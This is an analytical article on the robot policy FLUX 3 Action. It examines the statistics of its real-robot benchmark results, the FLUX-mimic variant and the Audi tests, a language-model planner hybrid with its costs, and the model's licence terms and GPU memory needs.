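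The score is an average over varied tasks that the developers did not specifically train the policy to perform. A company that needs only one task may get a much higher success rate by finetuning the model on demonstrations of that task. Without further training, the success rate might be much lower on a different robot arm or with different camera positions.

Anyone considering the model for a particular job therefore has to test it on that job. Yang and colleagues calculate that with ten attempts, a measured success rate near 50% could be off by about 30 points in either direction. For comparing policies that differ by less than ten points, they recommend at least 100 attempts per task, which narrows the uncertainty for each policy to about ten points either way.

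## How well does it work on real robots?

Positronic Robotics has tested FLUX 3 Action on a real robot arm. In September 2026, the model succeeded in 28 of 30 attempts, but in late November the company's public leaderboard listed its reliability as 63.7%, five percentage points below Cosmos 3 Nano. FLUX-mimic-x, a version of the other robot policy that uses the FLUX 3 backbone, ranked above both.

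### How PhAIL tests a policy

The leaderboard is called PhAIL (Physical AI Leaderboard). Positronic launched it in March, starting with a common warehouse job, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). Positronic makes software for training robot models and running them on different robots, according to Nebius, a cloud company and founding partner of the leaderboard. The first four policies on PhAIL came from other developers.

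Positronic's founder describes the method in *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026), a paper on those four policies, all VLAs. The robot was a Franka arm with a two-finger Robotiq gripper, one camera on the wrist and one looking over the arm's shoulder, which is close to the DROID set-up. It had to move wooden spoons, towels, scissors or batteries from one bin to another. Unlike RoboLab's rigid objects, the towels test whether a policy can handle things that deform.

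None of the four policies could do the job without finetuning. Positronic trained them all on the same 449 demonstrations, about 13 hours of robot operation, and mostly kept each developer's default settings. It chose not to tune the settings for each model, and Arkhangelskiy warns that tuning them could change the ranking.

During the test, a scheduler picks the next model at random, and the operator doesn't know which one is running. The operator can intervene only to stop the robot for safety, and counts the items afterwards. Someone else later reviews some of the videos to mark when each item landed in the bin. This reviewer can sometimes recognise a model by the way it moves, but doesn't change the number of successes.

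The random order matters because small changes around the robot can reverse a ranking. Positronic sometimes placed the outside camera and the target bin on opposite sides of the workspace, so that the other bin partly blocked the view. With a clear view, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 completed 57.8% of its items and π0.5 completed 51.1%. With the blocked view, GR00T dropped to 35.6%, behind π0.5 at 45.0%. If Positronic had tested the two policies on different days and somebody had moved the camera in between, it could have mistaken the effect of the camera for a difference between the models.

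### Why PhAIL measures time

With a 30-second limit, a policy that places a battery in 5 seconds gets the same credit as one that takes 29, and one that takes 31 seconds fails. PhAIL instead records the time $T$ that the robot needs for each item, and estimates the share of items it finishes within any given time $t$:

$$F(t) = P(T \le t)$$

If the robot loses an item outside the workspace, $T$ is infinite. The curve therefore levels off below 100%, and the gap is the share of items the robot would never finish. If the robot runs out of time, the analysis assumes only that $T$ was longer than the time observed. Running out of time was the most common problem for all four policies and ended 64% to 89% of their rollouts.

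To rank policies, Arkhangelskiy calculates an average time per item and divides the human average by it:

$$\text{average time} = \int_0^{\tau} \big(1 - F(t)\big)\,dt, \qquad \text{human-relative throughput} = \frac{\text{average time (human)}}{\text{average time (policy)}}$$

An item that the robot can't finish counts as 240 seconds, the limit $\tau$. The human steers the same arm by remote control. In the first round, people averaged 10.5 seconds per item and π0.5 averaged 77.7. Across the four kinds of object, π0.5 averaged 13.8% of human throughput, the highest score of any policy.

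Other models came first under other reasonable scoring methods. GR00T placed the most items within 30 seconds. ACT, a smaller model, was the most likely to beat the human on a randomly chosen pair of items because it was often quick when an attempt went well. However, its slow attempts pulled down its average.

Arkhangelskiy therefore uses a separate test to decide whether two policies differ at all. For each of the $J$ objects $o$, it finds the largest vertical gap between the curves of policies $a$ and $b$, and then averages the gaps:

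$$\bar{D} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{o} \max_t \big|F_o^{(a)}(t) - F_o^{(b)}(t)\big|$$

The test then draws many random samples from the pooled rollouts to estimate how large an average gap chance would produce. It usually detected the difference between GR00T and ACT with 25 rollouts per object, while comparing success rates at a fixed time limit did not reliably detect it even with 30. By a standard formula, detecting a five-point difference in success rate takes 600 to 1,500 pairs of rollouts per object. However, full curves help most when policies differ in speed, and would add little for two policies that work at the same pace and differ slightly in how often they fail.

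### The 30-attempt test in September

Le Fil IA gives only plain success counts for the September test, so the comparison has to rely on weaker statistics. The intervals below use the Clopper–Pearson method, which works well for small samples. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* applies the same method to robot success rates.

| Policy | Successes | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
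|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX 3 Action | 28 of 30 | 93.3% | 78–99% |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 27 of 30 | 90.0% | 73–98% |
| π0.5 | 13 of 30 | 43.3% | 25–63% |

FLUX 3 Action was clearly better than π0.5 in this test. If the two were equally good, a gap this wide would occur less than once in 10,000 tests. The lead could plausibly be anywhere from about 27 to 67 points. Cosmos 3 Nano's lead over π0.5 is also too large to plausibly be due to chance.

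The test is too small to show whether FLUX 3 Action or Cosmos 3 Nano is better. One failed twice and the other three times, and FLUX 3 Action's true success rate could be as much as 20 points higher or 13 points lower than Cosmos 3 Nano's. If the true rates were 93% and 90%, Positronic would need about 1,100 attempts with each model to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Le Fil IA's statement that the test confirms the gap seen on RoboLab therefore holds only for π0.5.

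These calculations treat every attempt as independent. In PhAIL's usual procedure, a rollout includes several items that share the same starting arrangement, so their results tend to be correlated. If the 30 attempts came from fewer rollouts, the true intervals are wider.

Le Fil IA names Positronic as the tester but doesn't say who commissioned or paid for the test. Blinding keeps an operator from favouring a model, but whoever commissions a test can still choose a task that suits one model or publish only a favourable result. Le Fil IA also leaves out the task, the finetuning data and the checkpoint that Positronic used.

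FLUX 3 Action succeeds in only 43% of attempts in simulation, and a real arm is not usually easier to control than a simulated one. So the real task was probably much simpler than the average RoboLab task, or the model had trained on it specifically. The choice of tasks can also determine which model ranks first. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a simulated benchmark of 42 tasks on which GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, briefly came first because enough of the tasks tested reasoning. It did badly on the tasks that needed precise movements, and might not have come first if there had been a few more of them.

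### The November leaderboard

In late November, PhAIL's table listed each policy's reliability and the number of tasks it completed per minute. The last column below is calculated from these two figures, assuming that reliability is the share of attempts that succeed and that only the time the robot spends working is counted.

| Controller | Reliability | Successful tasks per minute | Seconds per attempt (calculated) |
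|---|---|---|---|
| Human operator | 94.7% | 1.83 | 31 |
| FLUX-mimic-x | 71.2% | 3.08 | 14 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 68.7% | 1.24 | 33 |
| Praxis-1 | 65.7% | 1.72 | 23 |
| FLUX 3 Action | 63.7% | 1.59 | 24 |
| π0.5 | 55.6% | 1.58 | 21 |

FLUX 3 Action's reliability is 30 points below its September success rate, and Cosmos 3 Nano's is 21 points below. Both results are outside the models' September confidence intervals, so bad luck probably doesn't explain the drops. π0.5 scored 12 points higher than in September, which is within its interval. FLUX 3 Action's lead over π0.5 shrank from 50 points to eight.

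In the first round, people needed 10.5 seconds per item and almost never failed for good. In November, they needed 33 seconds per success and failed about one attempt in 20. A "task" in the new table is therefore probably longer or harder than moving one item, or Positronic now defines success more strictly. Arkhangelskiy had announced that the leaderboard would add insertion and small-parts assembly, which both demand more precision than dropping a spoon into a bin.

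Finetuning might explain why π0.5 caught up, which a harder task alone would not. If the policies had little or no training on the September task, their success depended mostly on earlier training, which favours a backbone trained on broad data. A few hundred demonstrations of one task can make up for much of that difference. In that case, the September result would be better evidence of how a policy handles an unfamiliar task, and the November result of how it performs after training.

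Most of the gaps in the November table are also small. Positronic would need about 1,400 attempts per model to reliably detect a five-point difference, such as the one between Cosmos 3 Nano and FLUX 3 Action. It would need about 9,000 to detect the two-point lead of Praxis-1, a much larger WAM from the video company Runway. Praxis-1's lead in simulation is small too, so neither result gives users much reason to run the larger model.

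### Why Cosmos 3 Nano is more reliable but slower

Cosmos 3 Nano takes about nine seconds longer per attempt than FLUX 3 Action. On a B200, computing time would explain only part of that difference, because each Cosmos 3 Nano call takes just 0.22 seconds longer. If the arm waits for every prediction and then carries out the whole chunk, FLUX 3 Action needs about 11 calls for a 24-second attempt, and the extra time over that many calls would be only 2.4 seconds. To account for all nine seconds, each call would have to take about 0.85 seconds longer, which could happen on a slower GPU. If Positronic overlaps computing with movement, even a delay of that size might not slow the arm.

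The arm's speed probably isn't the reason either, since the two models move the gripper at almost the same speed in simulation. Praxis-1 moves it more slowly than both, at 6.7 centimetres per second in simulation according to NVIDIA, but its attempts on real robots take slightly less time than FLUX 3 Action's.

Retrying could explain both of Cosmos 3 Nano's figures. A policy that backs off after a missed grasp and tries again will complete more tasks than one that gives up or drops the item, but its attempts will take longer. Anyone could settle this by counting the missed grasps and pauses in the videos PhAIL publishes for each rollout.

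Which of the two is more useful depends on what a failure costs. As Arkhangelskiy points out, real production also loses time to resets and human intervention, which the benchmark's timing leaves out. If a policy completes $s$ tasks per minute with reliability $r$, and each failure stops the robot for $R$ seconds, the time per success is

$$\frac{60}{s} + R\,\frac{1-r}{r}$$

Based on the November figures, FLUX 3 Action gets more done than Cosmos 3 Nano as long as each failure wastes less than about a minute and a half. Cosmos 3 Nano gets more done if failures waste more time than that, for example because someone has to walk over from another part of the building to pick up a dropped part.

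FLUX-mimic-x completes 68% more tasks per minute than the human operator. In the spring, the best policy was seven times slower than a person. But FLUX-mimic-x also fails more than once a minute, while the operator fails about once every ten minutes. If each failure delays work by more than about 38 seconds, the human gets more done. The comparison also favours the robot if the operator still steers the arm by remote control, as in the paper, because most people would be much faster with their own hands.

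### FLUX-mimic

FLUX-mimic adds a small action decoder to an early version of FLUX 3. The decoder turns that model's internal features into robot commands. Black Forest Labs' partner on the project is mimic robotics, a Zurich company that ETH Zurich researchers founded in 2024 and that builds its own robot hands.

mimic had developed this approach in an earlier system called mimic-video, which added action prediction to an existing video generator. According to Black Forest Labs, the mimic-video paper reports that such policies can learn from up to ten times less data than VLAs.

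The approach works only if a small decoder can extract the information it needs from the backbone's features. A network might represent everything about how a cable bends, but in a form that is as hard to decode as the camera image. Black Forest Labs credits Self-Flow, FLUX 3's training method, with making the features easier to decode, and the earlier test with frozen backbones supports this. FLUX-mimic did better still when the developers trained the backbone and the decoder together. They ran 20 trials per model, enough to detect a large advantage over older policies but not a small one.

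mimic robotics says that FLUX-mimic can learn a task from as little as 30 minutes of robot data, where earlier approaches needed 30 hours or more. That is a factor of 60, far more than the tenfold saving reported for mimic-video. Black Forest Labs credits Self-Flow with the improvement, but halving the training steps would not close that gap. The figure of 30 minutes depends on the difficulty of the task, and mimic doesn't name the task or the earlier approaches. An easy task for FLUX-mimic and a hard one for its predecessors could account for much of the difference.

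The backbone takes less than 80 milliseconds to compute features from its input on an RTX 5090, a consumer GPU. The whole system reacts in 101 milliseconds, which leaves about 20 for the cameras, the decoder, communication between programs and the motors. mimic also runs computation while the robot is moving.

The guidance-distilled version of FLUX 3 Action takes almost the same time, 102 milliseconds, but it runs on a B200, a much more powerful GPU, and that figure excludes the cameras and motors. FLUX-mimic saves time because it doesn't have to finish a video, and its backbone may also be smaller. Black Forest Labs argues that better features allow a backbone with fewer layers, but doesn't give the size of FLUX-mimic's backbone. In the worst case, the robot can take longer than 101 milliseconds to react, as with any policy that predicts in chunks.

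### The tests at Audi

Black Forest Labs lists several factory jobs for FLUX-mimic: sorting parts into trays, inserting electronic control units into tight fixtures, assembling components, and handling seals and cables. Seals and cables bend differently each time, which makes them hard for conventional robots to handle. People still do much of this work because Audi builds so many variants of its cars that reprogramming a robot for each would cost too much.

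Air Street, an investor in Black Forest Labs, describes a robot in Audi's Production Lab that inserts a control unit into its fixture and, when it misses a grasp, corrects itself and tries again. Black Forest Labs argues that no set of demonstrations covers every possible mistake, so the ability to recover must come from the backbone's general knowledge of the world. That may be true, but human operators also miss grasps and try again, and the demonstrations they record may include those corrections. To show that the ability comes from the backbone, mimic would have to remove those corrections from the training data and test whether the robot still recovers.

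Christoph Schneider of the Audi Production Lab says FLUX-mimic has handled soft objects in ways that "would have been simply impossible with conventional robotics". His account is useful evidence because Audi knows its production problems and has long experience with industrial robots. But neither Audi nor the two developers give the success rate, the time per part, the number of robots or how often a person had to step in. Without these figures, a factory manager can't work out whether the robot would save money.

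The companies also describe the project's progress differently. Schneider speaks of "testing and deploying" the system, and Black Forest Labs says it runs on a production line. However, in the same press release that quotes Schneider, a mimic founder says the company wants to prove that FLUX-mimic can meet Audi's demands on real production lines. The system has clearly worked at Audi in some form, but the public evidence doesn't show that it is in regular use there.

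### What could explain FLUX-mimic-x's lead?

FLUX-mimic-x scores 7.5 points higher than FLUX 3 Action on reliability and completes almost twice as many tasks per minute. Both build on FLUX 3, so the gap probably comes mainly from how each model produces actions, what data it learned from, and how its developers set it up for the test, rather than from the backbone's general knowledge.

A separate decoder might be more accurate because it can specialise in precise movements, while FLUX 3 Action's network has to generate video and commands at the same time. The decoder also saves computing time, but probably too little to matter here. On a B200, FLUX 3 Action would spend only about one of its 24 seconds per attempt waiting for predictions. Even without that wait, it would still be nine seconds slower than FLUX-mimic-x.

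Most of the difference must therefore come from what the arm does, which depends heavily on data and tuning. A policy learns the pace of the people who demonstrated the task, including their pauses. FLUX-mimic-x takes less than half as long per attempt as PhAIL's human operator. If it learned from demonstrations at a similar pace, its developers probably cut the pauses or made the arm execute commands faster than in the recordings. Either change would also work with FLUX 3 Action. mimic specialises in making policies run quickly and smoothly on real machines, so it very likely worked on the speed of FLUX-mimic-x.

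The training data may also have differed. In the first round, Positronic trained every policy itself on the same recordings, but PhAIL is open to submissions. A developer who prepares its own entry can spend weeks tuning settings that a default recipe leaves unchanged. If mimic did so and Positronic trained FLUX 3 Action with standard settings, the table compares a carefully tuned system with an off-the-shelf model.

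FLUX-mimic-x's lead is therefore weak evidence against joint video and action prediction. A fair test of the two designs would need the same FLUX 3 backbone, demonstrations and arm speed, and several hundred attempts with each design.

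## Should a reasoning model plan for it, or replace it?

Black Forest Labs also tested FLUX 3 Action as part of a larger system, in which GPT-6 Astra gave it instructions. Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a reasoning model, a large language model that works through a problem in text before it answers. The company argues that such models plan well and cope with unfamiliar situations, but are too large and slow to control a robot alone. A small, fast policy could handle the movements.

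However, Astra can control a robot arm without such a policy. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes how an OpenAI employee connected Astra to a cheap arm and some brushes, and Astra painted a good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge after five iterations. Earlier language models mostly gave high-level instructions for another model to carry out, whereas Astra can specify the exact positions the gripper should move to.

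There are also options in between. When Anthropic tested language models on robots, it let the models set motor torques directly, write controller code, train a controller, or steer a pretrained policy. BFL's hybrid takes the last approach.

### How the hybrid works

The idea goes back to SayCan, a system from Google researchers in April 2022. Its language model split a request such as cleaning up a spill into short steps, including getting a rag and going to the spill.

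In BFL's hybrid, Astra plans the task and checks the results, and FLUX 3 Action carries out short instructions. Suppose someone asks a robot to sort the cups on a table by size. Astra might look at the camera image, choose the small red cup, and send "put the small red cup in the left bin". FLUX 3 Action would then predict the movements one chunk at a time. When control returns to Astra, it would look at a new image and either send the next instruction or repeat the last one.

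Checking can make a large difference, even if the policy itself gets no better. If a task has $n$ steps, the policy succeeds at each with probability $q$, and Astra allows up to $k$ tries per step, the chance of finishing the task is

$$P = \big(1-(1-q)^k\big)^n$$

If a task has four steps and the policy has an 80% chance of success on each try, it finishes 41% of tasks with one try per step and 97% with up to three. The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success and that Astra notices every failure. If Astra noticed only 70% of failures, the policy would finish 74% of tasks with up to three tries per step.

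It is unclear whether Astra would notice that many. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (2026), Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues tested five Claude models, Anthropic's counterparts to Astra, in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when they read about a situation, but often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The team designed the situations to provoke failures, so real-world failure rates should be lower. Still, a planner that misreads the scene can send a good policy to the wrong object, or approve a step that failed.

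Le Fil IA reports that in BFL's experiment, the hybrid solved 90% of episodes with Astra at low reasoning effort, while Astra alone at maximum effort solved 100%. The hybrid cost $8.77 and took 8 minutes per success, compared with $13.47 and over 16 minutes for Astra alone. Reasoning effort controls how much text the model generates before it answers, and users pay for that text.

Le Fil IA doesn't list the tasks or give the number of episodes, so the ten-point difference in reliability is hard to interpret. With 20 episodes each, the difference would be two failures against none, and two equally reliable systems would differ by that much about half the time. With 100 episodes each, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

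### What "53.64% more success per dollar" compares

The two costs reported by Le Fil IA appear to be the source of the headline figure from Black Forest Labs:

$$\frac{13.47}{8.77} \approx 1.536$$

For $100, the hybrid would solve about 11.4 episodes and Astra alone about 7.4. In other words, the hybrid makes each success 35% cheaper.

But part of the saving may come from turning down Astra's effort rather than from adding FLUX 3 Action. The hybrid uses Astra at low effort, while the other system uses it at its most expensive setting. To separate the two effects, BFL would need to report how Astra alone does at low effort.

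That result could reverse the ranking. If Astra alone at low effort solved 70% of episodes for $6.14 per attempt, each success would cost $8.77, the same as with the hybrid. If it cost less per attempt at that success rate, Astra alone would give more successes per dollar. At medium effort, it might also solve every episode for less than $13.47.

The hybrid may do better at low effort, though, because calculating where a gripper should go, and from which angle, requires more careful spatial reasoning than deciding which cup comes next. Lower effort might therefore harm direct control much more than planning. If so, FLUX 3 Action makes the cheaper setting usable.

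The experiment also doesn't show that the policy has to be FLUX 3 Action. Generating eight minutes of continuous motion on a B200 takes about 23 seconds with the guidance-distilled checkpoint and 72 seconds with Cosmos 3 Nano. Even at $10 an hour for the GPU, the difference is about 14 cents. Nearly all of the $8.77 must be for Astra, so FLUX 3 Action's speed advantage over other policies hardly affects the hybrid's cost.

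How often the policy carries out an instruction correctly matters much more, because every failure requires another call to Astra. FLUX 3 Action does this more reliably than π0.5 both in simulation and on a real arm, so it would probably also work better with Astra. Testing Astra with π0.5 would show how much better. The guidance-distilled checkpoint is probably a better choice for a hybrid than the step-distilled one, which is faster but less reliable.

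The robot also seems to have spent most of the 8 minutes waiting for Astra or repeating failed steps, unless BFL's tasks were much longer than PhAIL's. On PhAIL, FLUX 3 Action needs about 24 seconds per attempt, so 8 minutes would be enough for 20 attempts.

Success per dollar is also a strange way to choose between these systems, since it heavily favors any cheap policy. On PhAIL, FLUX 3 Action completes 1.59 tasks per minute without a planner, or about 3 cents per success if computing costs $3 an hour. PhAIL's tasks are probably simpler than the ones BFL gave the hybrid, but as long as the small model sometimes succeeds, no plausible difference in difficulty would offset a nearly 300-fold difference in cost per success. The reason to pay for Astra is that some tasks require planning the small model can't do.

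Whether the hybrid is cheaper also depends on the cost of failures. If the $8.77 includes Astra's bills for failed episodes, the hybrid remains cheaper than Astra alone as long as each failure causes less than about $42 of further damage or delay. A cup that lands beside a bin probably costs less than that, but a broken laboratory sample probably doesn't.

### How much a better interface saves

Robocurve's tests on real robot arms give another reason for caution about BFL's comparison. Robocurve, a startup that develops robot tests for AI models, argues in its profile at the startup accelerator Y Combinator that models that look strong in simulation can do much worse in the real world. It takes part of its test from *RoboDojo* (2026), an academic benchmark with both simulated and real tasks.

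In November, Robocurve tested GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version of the model in BFL's hybrid. It scored 97% through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 66% through a simpler interface. Codex lets the model write and run programs, so it can build its own tools for a task instead of issuing every command separately.

Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a Robocurve experiment that shows where the savings come from. Robot arms had to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, Astra often had to produce a new response before the arms could continue. Robocurve then used Codex to develop tools that let Astra adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once. The model and its call limit stayed the same.

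Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original controls and 10 of 10 with the new ones. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the average cost per attempt fell from $164.34 to $12.72. Ten attempts with each is a small sample, but two equally reliable systems would differ this much only about 3% of the time.

Because half of the original attempts failed, the cost per success fell even more, from about $329 to $12.72. That is a 26-fold reduction, compared with 1.54-fold for BFL's hybrid. If a better interface made Astra alone 35% cheaper in BFL's experiment, the hybrid's cost advantage would disappear.

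In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) gives another example of how much the connection between model and robot matters. He tested Astra on a two-armed Trossen robot. When Astra chose movements directly from what it saw, it succeeded in 90% of attempts at a hard object-selection test, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it could only pick ready-made motions from text descriptions, it succeeded in 25% of attempts at an easier test.

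| System | Task | Success | Cost per success | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra at low effort with FLUX 3 Action | BFL's hybrid test | 90% | $8.77 | 8 min |
| Astra alone at maximum effort | BFL's hybrid test | 100% | $13.47 | over 16 min |
| Astra, original controls | Robocurve's bottles | 50% | $329 (calculated) | 16.6 min |
| Astra, new controls | Robocurve's bottles | 100% | $12.72 | 4 min |
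| Astra, direct control | Toropov's object selection | 90% | about $5.60 (calculated) | – |

The table can't rank the systems, because the tasks differ and BFL's times are per success while Robocurve's are medians per attempt. But it gives some idea of whether BFL compared its hybrid with a badly connected Astra. Astra alone cost about as much in BFL's test as in Robocurve's with the new controls, which suggests that it wasn't badly connected. Its time was closer to Robocurve's result with the original controls, although maximum effort could explain that.

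Toropov's 25% result is not strong evidence against hybrids, even though Astra also communicates with FLUX 3 Action in words, because FLUX 3 Action sees the table too. It can adapt the same instruction to wherever the cup is, whereas someone has to choose a ready-made motion that suits the scene.

### Where language models still struggle

According to Understanding Robots, Astra reasoned well on RoboDojo's simulated tasks but lacked precision, while the best specialised policies were more precise but did badly on tasks that depended on meaning. This is the best argument for a hybrid in which a reasoning model plans and a specialised policy carries out the movements.

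However, Astra's weakness may not last. Playground, which combines results from several robot benchmarks into an index, reports no measurable progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026. Over the next three months, the leading policy's odds of success on these tasks rose 21-fold, according to *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). General language models now rank first and second in the overall index, ahead of every dedicated policy. Language-model agents also hold the top two places on RoboLab.

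Language models have also improved quickly at controlling humanoid robots, but from a lower starting point. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests how well they control a simulated Unitree G1 in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises a task five times and keeps only its own notes and code for the ten scored attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100, including partial credit, and the September version scored 46.1.

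Most of the remaining problems involved hands. Laurente-Ticong reports that all nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without moving the packages, but none put any laundry in the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they put only five dishes in the rack in total. Whenever a model placed a box on a shelf, the robot pressed it between its palms instead of gripping it.

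Even here, the language models didn't control every movement. A separate controller kept the robot balanced, because language models respond too slowly to stop a fall. FLUX 3 Action could similarly handle grasping, though it would first need finetuning for the G1's three-fingered hands.

Another simulated benchmark, Robots' Last Exam, tests whole jobs such as preparing a drink. In one mode, the models control free-floating grippers, without the limits of a robot's body. Claude Fable 5.2 completed five of 16 jobs in this mode and GPT-6.2 Astra completed one, according to the Vietnamese article *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot làm trọn vẹn công việc*. When they controlled a simulated two-armed robot, none of the nine models completed a job.

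A policy such as FLUX 3 Action could help control the robot's body, but the results with floating grippers suggest that this would solve only part of the problem. Even without a body to control, the best model failed 11 of 16 jobs. It did better on short, separate tasks with a prepared starting state, completing 46 of 80. Over a long job, small mistakes accumulate, and the model has to keep track of what it has already done. A hybrid would still depend on the language model to keep track.

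### What a dedicated policy costs

Robocurve also tested Dream-1, a world action model that controls robots through an online service. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) presents it as able to work with new two-armed robots without demonstrations from them, and gives a starting price of $3 an hour. In Robocurve's test, Dream-1 cost $0.15 per trial, equivalent to three minutes at that rate, compared with $9.46 for Astra through Codex.

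Dream-1 is therefore about 63 times as cheap per trial. If Astra's score of 97% is its success rate, Dream-1 would need to succeed only about once in 65 trials to match its computing cost per success. But somebody has to deal with the failures. Let $c$ be the computing cost of a trial, $r$ the success rate and $F$ the cost of each failure, such as the wages of a person who puts the objects back. The full cost per success is

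$$\frac{c + (1-r)F}{r}$$

If Dream-1 succeeded half the time, it would be cheaper than Astra as long as each failure cost less than about $10. A failure costs far less than that if someone only has to pick up a spoon, but can easily cost more if it stops a production line.

Dedicated policies are also much faster. Understanding Robots reports that Astra has to pause for seconds at a time to decide on its next movement, so it can be too slow to catch a bottle rolling off a table. The guidance-distilled checkpoint takes about a tenth of a second on a B200 to predict the next two seconds.

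Researchers disagree about how long dedicated policies will stay in use. Chong Zhang, a PhD student at ETH Zurich, told Understanding Robots that one large model could eventually both reason and act very well. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubts that Astra will replace dedicated policies, because it is slow, reacts badly to sudden changes and is too large to run on a robot. Robots would probably still need a small local model in case the internet connection failed.

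Price could also slow the change. If recent progress continues, Playground expects that within a year the best system will complete 90% of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark, taking minutes and costing about $12 per task. That would still be much too expensive for moving parts from one bin to another all day. BFL's hybrid is also too expensive for this work. It costs $8.77 for 8 minutes, or about $66 an hour, which is more than most warehouse workers earn.

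### Does a better interface make the hybrid unnecessary?

Robocurve's tools save money much as FLUX 3 Action does. They let the robot make several movements for each answer from Astra. The bottle experiment therefore supports BFL's basic argument that a slow, expensive model shouldn't have to control every movement.

It also shows that ordinary software can provide much of this benefit. A hybrid already avoids many of the pauses that Robocurve removed, so better tools would probably help Astra alone more than the hybrid. BFL's 53.64% may then overstate what FLUX 3 Action adds to an Astra with good tools, and the hybrid might even be more expensive than using that Astra alone.

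If Astra sends ten commands at once and a bottle starts to tip after the third, the arm carries out the other seven anyway, unless Astra has written a program that checks for this. FLUX 3 Action can respond to the tipping bottle in its next chunk of actions. It has also learned from demonstrations how to handle objects that are hard to describe in code, such as a towel that folds differently each time. The hybrid should therefore help most with soft or moving objects, while a few good commands may be enough for bottles standing still on a table.

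Developers can combine these methods. Astra could call FLUX 3 Action to grasp a towel and send direct commands to move the arm across an empty table. A better interface would make that combination easier to build. It would also let BFL test its hybrid against a stronger competitor, Astra at low effort with good control tools and no dedicated policy.

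## What can people do with the released weights?

Anyone can download FLUX 3 Action, run it on one high-end graphics card and finetune it for a research robot. Companies that want to use it in production will probably need to buy commercial rights from Black Forest Labs (BFL).

### What Black Forest Labs published

Black Forest Labs put the weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and the code in a GitHub repository called flux-action. The accompanying report covers pretraining, midtraining, finetuning and the changes that speed the model up.

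The release doesn't include the training data, although some of it is public, including DROID and Egocentric-100K. The latter is a collection of first-person video that the company Build AI shares under a permissive licence and that BFL used for FLUX 3. Without the rest, outsiders can't tell whether a task is new to the model. If it handles a stapler well, it may have generalised from other objects or learned from many videos of staplers.

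All three checkpoints have RoboLab scores, so they presumably produce commands for the DROID arm. A laboratory with a DROID set-up can try the model without further training. Other users have to adapt it first, as Move the Needle's *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026) points out.

### What the licence allows

BFL released the model under its "FLUX Kommunity" licence, which Le Fil IA describes as non-commercial. That may be a simplification, because some AI developers' community licences let small companies use a model commercially for free, and BFL promotes an image generator with the same licence to businesses. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), teams that have to keep their data in-house can evaluate and adapt that generator on their own machines. A company would need to check the licence text that comes with the weights to know what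 it may do.

Black Forest Labs' earlier *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* made models free for "non-commercial and non-production use". If the new licence has similar limits, a university can finetune FLUX 3 Action and publish the results. A company can probably test it on a robot in its laboratory, since BFL invites such evaluations of the image model. The company would need commercial rights once the robot packed orders for customers, because that is production use.

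This requirement would normally still apply to a finetuned model, because the new version contains BFL's parameters in altered form. It might also apply to people who use only the code, since the earlier licence covered software and source code as well as weights.

Such limits restrict a robot policy more than an image generator. If the licence allows commercial use of the pictures, a designer can make a picture once and use it for years without running the model again. A robot policy's output is movement, so a factory benefits only while the model is running.

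Black Forest Labs (BFL) sells commercial rights to some of its open models, but its standard licenses may not cover FLUX 3 Action. Its *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2026), last revised four weeks before the model came out, apply to "certain FLUX AI Models". The full title of the terms mentions "FLUX [dev]", but FLUX 3 Action's name doesn't include "[dev]", a label BFL gives to some of its open models.

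Black Forest Labs' Self-Serve Dev License offers instant commercial rights, but asks customers who plan to generate more than a million images a month to contact the company. That limit makes little sense for a robot, because a single robot working around the clock at one call every 2.13 seconds would make about 1.2 million calls a month, each of which generates a whole video clip. A company using the model to run robots would probably have to negotiate a price with Black Forest Labs directly.

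### How rivals' terms compare

Runway released Praxis-1 on 11 November 2026 under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence. It allows companies to use, change and sell the model without paying or asking permission. When they pass the model on, they have to include the licence and copyright notices and mark the files they changed. The licence also covers any Runway patents that the model necessarily uses, but a company loses those patent rights if it sues anyone claiming that the model infringes a patent.

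NVIDIA released earlier Cosmos models under its own Open Model License, which also allows commercial use. If Cosmos 3 Nano has similar terms, both of FLUX 3 Action's closest open rivals are easier for businesses to use than it is. The three models have similar success rates on real robots, so the licence may matter more to a company.

The main drawback of Praxis-1 is its size. It has almost four times as many parameters as FLUX 3 Action, so its weights alone take up more than 50 GB in 16-bit precision, too much for any consumer graphics card. A company may still prefer to buy a larger GPU once rather than pay for a licence for every robot.

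### What hardware the model needs

According to Le Fil IA, FLUX 3 Action needs 32 GB of GPU memory in BF16, measured on an H200, or 24 GB in FP8. Its 7 billion parameters take up 14 GB in BF16 (two bytes each) and 7 GB in FP8 (one byte each), which accounts for almost all of the 8 GB difference. The remaining 17 or 18 GB probably holds the networks that process text and video, and intermediate results.

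| GPU | Memory | BF16 (32 GB) | FP8 (24 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 (data centre) | about 180 GB | Yes | Yes |
| H200 (data centre) | 141 GB | Yes | Yes |
| RTX PRO 6000 (workstation) | 96 GB | Yes | Yes |
| RTX 5090 (consumer) | 32 GB | No room to spare | Yes |
| RTX 4090 (consumer) | 24 GB | No | No room to spare |

The model can run out of memory on a card with none to spare if another program uses the GPU or the robot has more cameras than the DROID set-up. FP8 is the safer choice on an RTX 5090, particularly since it seems to reduce accuracy only slightly.

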